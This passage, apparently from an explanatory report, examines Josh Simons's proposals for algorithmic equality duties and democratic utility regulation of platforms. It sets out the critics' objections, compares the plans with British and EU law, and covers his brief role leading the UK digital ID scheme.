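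The ruling also contains a finding that supports Simons's argument. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest was video that the company's algorithms recommended. A ranking algorithm has far more to choose from when it can show anyone's videos than when it can show only friends' posts. Meta's algorithms therefore gained more control over what each user saw, even as the company came to look less like a monopoly.

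Similarly, Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 3% in 2020 to 20% in 2025, while Facebook's share went from 36% to 38%. TikTok seems to have gained this kind of power without Facebook losing it. In January 2026 a group of investors that included Oracle took over TikTok's American business, with plans to retrain its recommendation algorithm. TikTok's users had no more say in that than Facebook's users have in Facebook's algorithm. The 2020 paper's focus on Facebook and Google is more dated than its objection to private control of ranking.

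AI chatbots may be the bigger threat to Google's position. Mehta cited their rise as a reason for restraint in his 2025 decision. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries and territories that year, 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25, and those shares have very likely grown since. But Google has put AI-written summaries at the top of its own results. When Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Publishers who depended on Google for readers in 2020 still do, but the summaries leave them with fewer.

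## What does Simons want governments to do?

Simons has two main proposals. First, he wants institutions to examine how a predictive tool will affect equality before they use it. His book calls this proposal the AI Equality Act, though there is no record of him using that name in an interview. He and Eli Frankel published most of its components in their 2022 paper, without the name. Second, he wants Facebook and Google to become utilities that citizens help to run. He argued for utility regulation in his 2020 interview with CJR and discussed democratic utilities on The Anti-Dystopians.

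### The AI Equality Act

Under the Act, Simons and Frankel would place positive equality duties on government agencies and on private companies in sectors that the law defines. Before using a tool, an institution would have to study its likely effects on different groups, compare other ways of designing it, and take reasonable steps to understand and address any disparities. It would set out the results in an Equality Impact Assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments done before large building projects.

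The burden would depend on the institution. Mortgage lenders, credit agencies and companies like Facebook might have to assess every major system and regularly send the reports to a regulator, which could ask for the data behind them. A small start-up might only have to do one evaluation a year, and could keep the results private.

A hypothetical example shows how a positive equality duty differs from suing after the event. A bank could use either of two models to assess mortgage applications. The first approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and the bank expects 4.0% of its borrowers to default. The second approves 69% and 58%, with expected defaults of 4.2%. If the bank uses the first model and a rejected applicant sues, the applicant has to find the second. The ACLU of Oregon explains that people who bring such claims in the United States must prove with statistics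 that the algorithm hurts a protected group more than others, and show that a fairer alternative was available. Companies can make this harder by withholding their algorithms as trade secrets. Under a positive equality duty, the bank would have to look for the second model itself before it turned anyone down. It could still choose the first, but would have to justify the choice.

The duties would also deal with the lawyers' objection in the job-ads example. The law would presume that a company may use gender or race in a model if doing so is part of a reasonable effort to meet its duty and there is strong evidence that it will reduce inequality. This is the plan's boldest part and probably the hardest to enact in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, a year after the paper came out.

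Simons and Frankel would make existing civil rights regulators or a new AI Platform Agency responsible for enforcement. The regulator would check that institutions were doing their own assessments, and could use tax breaks or large fines to encourage them. It wouldn't approve each system in advance.

It isn't clear how much the duty would demand. In the paper, institutions must show that they have taken reasonable steps "to consider how best to advance equality". In the book, as Boston Review quotes it, they must make reasonable efforts to ensure that systems "do not compound social inequalities" and, in some contexts, reduce them. The bank could meet the paper's standard by writing a thoughtful memo and still use the first model, which would be harder under the book's standard.

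### Britain's public sector equality duty

Britain already has a weaker version of this duty. Since 2011, public bodies have had to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Simons and Frankel suggest it as a model but would extend it much further. The British duty covers private companies only when they carry out public functions, so it would apply to a council that used something like the AFST but not to a bank or Facebook.

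In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its use of live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had brought the case. The judges had no clear evidence of bias, but they found that the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the judges didn't accept that as an excuse.

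Simons wants something close to this, but earlier. The force had been scanning crowds since 2017, and it took a member of the public three years to establish that it should have checked first. A regulator that asked for assessments in advance could have raised the question at the start.

Others also wanted a broader British law. In 2020, the Institute for the Future of Work's Equality Task Force, on which Simons sat, proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, also based on advance assessments. Parliament has not passed such an act.

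### Democratic utilities

Utility regulation is simplest when people agree on what the service is for. Nearly everyone wants trains to run and water to be clean, so a regulator can set standards and prices and check that the company keeps to them. Simons and Ghosh argue that people disagree much more about the goals of a company that organises public debate. Citizens disagree about what counts as hate speech, for example, and a regulator who decided for them would have much the same power that Simons objects to Mark Zuckerberg having. According to Boston Review, this is why the book goes beyond ordinary utility regulation and proposes that citizens "co-design" the infrastructure.

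The 2020 paper sets out four obligations, most of which would probably need an act of Congress. The companies would have to respect public values such as equal access, privacy and non-discrimination. Facebook could no longer run a job-ads system that simply repeats the patterns in past clicks.

The companies would also have to disclose different information to different audiences. Citizens would get a plain account of what the ranking algorithms are designed to do, with statistics on the results. Regulators could ask for training data and the outcomes the models predict, and approved researchers could get anonymised data. Simons and Ghosh don't think the companies need to publish their source code, because citizens care more about a system's effects than its workings.

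The third obligation is a firewall between the advertising business and the part of the company that governs public debate. Simons and Ghosh take the idea from newspapers, which try to keep advertisers out of editorial decisions. It is harder to see where the wall would go at Facebook, which by their figures got more than 98% of its revenue from advertising. A newspaper sells space beside articles its editors chose for other reasons, whereas Facebook's ranking produces the attention that advertisers pay for. Engineers who never spoke to the sales staff would still know that their budget depended on how long people stayed on the site. A firewall would probably also need a rule about what the engineers may optimise for.

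Simons and Ghosh would involve citizens in such decisions, and consider this fourth obligation the most important. They propose citizen juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence and reach a judgement together. Small juries would help design high-stakes moderation algorithms, and larger ones would meet occasionally on bigger questions such as political advertising. Citizens would also discuss one issue with decision-makers at monthly "mini-publics", which would be recorded and open to everyone. Regulators and company executives would agree on the agenda, which gives the companies a good deal of influence over what citizens discuss. The paper also leaves open whether a company must do what a jury recommends.

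Neither the CJR article nor the podcast's listing mentions firewalls or juries. In the interview, Simons spoke in general terms, praising the utility concept as a way to think about how different kinds of corporation can threaten democracy.

### Are the remedies strong enough?

Lily Hu accepts Simons's account of the companies' power but doubts that firewalls, citizens' assemblies and better corporate decision-making can overcome the profit motive. She complains that he only "casually" mentions the need to put democracy before capitalism, and expects that this change "will not come without a fight".

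All four obligations that Simons and Ghosh propose would be legal requirements. In a note to the paper, they write that companies' good intentions erode unless there is "a credible threat of force" behind them. But they don't say who would pay for the lost revenue, or how a law would pass when companies can afford to lobby against it. Other supporters of utility regulation would ban targeted advertising on essential platforms, which would directly target the motive that worries Hu. Her objection is strongest against the firewall, which leaves the business model in place.

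Klikauer objects from further left. He mocks the idea that one can "regulate capitalism and corporations and all will be fine", but then calls treating the companies as utilities a "surprisingly good suggestion". He compares them with water and sewage, which misses the point of a democratic utility, since people don't disagree about what sewers are for. He proposes no remedy of his own.

The activist Cory Doctorow fears that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. He told CJR that only monopolies can afford rules with high compliance costs. In an interview on Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's website, he described a future where the companies accept "golden chains" from regulators who used to be their executives, and in return never face a challenger. Simons's lighter duties for small companies partly address the worry about costs. Citizen juries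 might help with the worry about regulators, since people chosen from the public have no career in the industry to protect. Still, Simons and Ghosh had both worked for Facebook by the time they wrote the paper, which gives some support to Doctorow's point that the expertise comes from inside the industry.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued against widening participation in AI decisions at all, partly because it takes too many resources. Simons would need to keep the number of juries small, or people would stop turning up.

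### Free speech

A government with power over ranking could use it to make its critics harder to find. To prevent this, Simons proposes giving the power to citizens instead of officials, but officials would still write the law, and regulators would help set the agenda.

He and Ghosh cite a worrying precedent for their firewalls, the Radio Act of 1927, which gave American broadcasters licences on condition that they served the public interest. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, who chairs the agency that now enforces this condition, suggested that television stations could face consequences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. If Facebook had operated under a similar condition, an official could have made the same kind of threat about its feed.

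American courts might strike down parts of the plan. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects Facebook's and YouTube's choices when they select and order posts under their own content rules. The Court did not decide how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Transparency rules have a better chance of surviving than a jury with power over the ranking. Britain and the EU have more room to experiment because they have no First Amendment.

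### Meta's community forums

Meta has tried something like Simons's citizen juries, though no law required it to. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, talked in small groups online, asked experts questions and then answered the survey again. About four in five said they would recommend the format to companies for making such decisions.

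A second forum, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about generative AI. Most thought a chatbot should be able to use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew.

Meta published the results and said they would inform its work, but it never promised to follow them. It later gave its assistant a memory, in line with what participants had accepted, though it had commercial reasons to do so anyway. In October 2025 it announced that in most countries it would also use people's conversations with the assistant to choose their ads, which goes well beyond improving the assistant's answers.

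Meta seems to have made its bigger decisions without consulting the forums. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Simons wants citizens to debate questions like this, but there is no sign that Meta put it to a forum. Meta's Oversight Board said the company had acted hastily.

The forums show that thousands of strangers can discuss a technical subject sensibly. They are poor evidence that participation restrains a company, because Meta chose the questions and could ignore the answers. From 2009, Facebook treated users' votes on changes to its policies as binding if 30% of users took part. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the company's proposals, but this was far less than 1% of users, and Facebook abolished the votes. A jury chosen by lot would avoid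 the problem of turnout, but the company would still hold the power unless the law required it to act on the jury's decision, or at least to explain publicly why it won't.

### British and EU law in 2026

Several recent laws resemble parts of Simons's programme, though there is no evidence that he influenced any of them.

Britain's digital markets regime, in force since January 2025, lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" if it has entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then write rules for that company alone and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It gave Google this status for its search business in October 2025. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to show that its rankings are fair and to let publishers keep their content out of its AI summaries. These requirements resemble the first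 two obligations Simons proposes, but the regime exists to help competitors and consumers, and the CMA makes the decisions, though citizens can respond to its consultations.

The EU's Digital Services Act fits his reasons for regulating more closely. The largest platforms and search engines must assess each year whether their systems endanger elections, public debate or fundamental rights, and then reduce the risks. They must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and offer users a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can therefore opt out of ranking based on profiling, but they have no say in how the main feed works.

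For predictive tools, the nearest equivalent is the EU's AI Act. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing as high-risk, and makes their developers look for bias in the training data. Public bodies, and banks that score borrowers, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is a narrow version of the permission that Simons and Frankel want. The Act doesn't require anyone to reduce an inequality that existed before the tool. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

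Britain has no comparable AI law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) covers the prime minister's speech of 30 November, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a bill. Waiting for them makes some sense for advanced AI, which any of several countries could build. There is less reason to delay equality duties, since Parliament can require British banks and employers to assess their tools without other countries' agreement.

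### Digital ID

Simons had one chance to apply his ideas in government, when he took charge of the national digital ID scheme, including its public consultation, in January 2026. Keir Starmer had announced the scheme in September 2025, which surprised many people, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Josh Simons to lead digital ID scheme* (2026). Simons had the job for about seven weeks, going by the dates in his official government biography, *Josh Simons MP*.

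The government originally planned to make the ID compulsory for people starting a job, but dropped this in mid-January after months of opposition. On 15 January Simons answered an urgent question about the change in the Commons. Westminster Brief's *Digital ID* (2026) records him presenting the scheme mainly as a way to make public services work better for "ordinary working people". A week later he called it a vital part of the country's "infrastructure", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Under his own theory, whoever controls infrastructure people depend on owes them a say in how it works.

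His answers to MPs didn't go that far. One asked whether the government would need Parliament's approval before making digital ID a condition of access to work, public services or social security. Simons replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), that Parliament would scrutinise legislation "in the usual way" where legislation was required. His answer didn't cover what ministers could do without legislation. He was more forthcoming about consulting the public, promising in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) that there would be no final decisions until after the consultation.

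The consultation opened on 10 March, ten days after he left, and included a People's Panel very like one of his own proposals. Civil Service World's *Darren Jones* describes a panel of 100 to 120 people, chosen by lottery to represent the country. Jones, the minister who launched it, called the panel a "gamble", because its members would vote at the end on whether they liked the scheme and what conditions to attach. The Cabinet Office's *People's Panel on Digital ID* promises seven workshops and says the recommendations will "help shape the next steps", so the vote doesn't bind ministers. Simons had been responsible for preparing the consultation, but no published source says the panel was his idea.

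By Simons's own standards, the process is better than most British consultations but still falls short, because the government asked citizens how to build a digital ID only after it had decided to have one. It did leave real choices open. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that the design of the government's digital wallet was still under debate in September 2026.

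Accountability got worse after Simons left. In June the Cabinet Office brought in leaders from business and civil society to advise on the scheme. The group is supposed to scrutinise it independently. But The News International's *UK confirms digital ID watchdog will operate in ‘secret’, sparking backlash* (2026) reports that his successor, James Frith, confirmed the group would not publish its minutes, and that he wouldn't answer MPs' questions about its budget or how the government chose its members. In 2020 Simons and Ghosh had wanted Facebook's mini-publics to record and publish their discussions.
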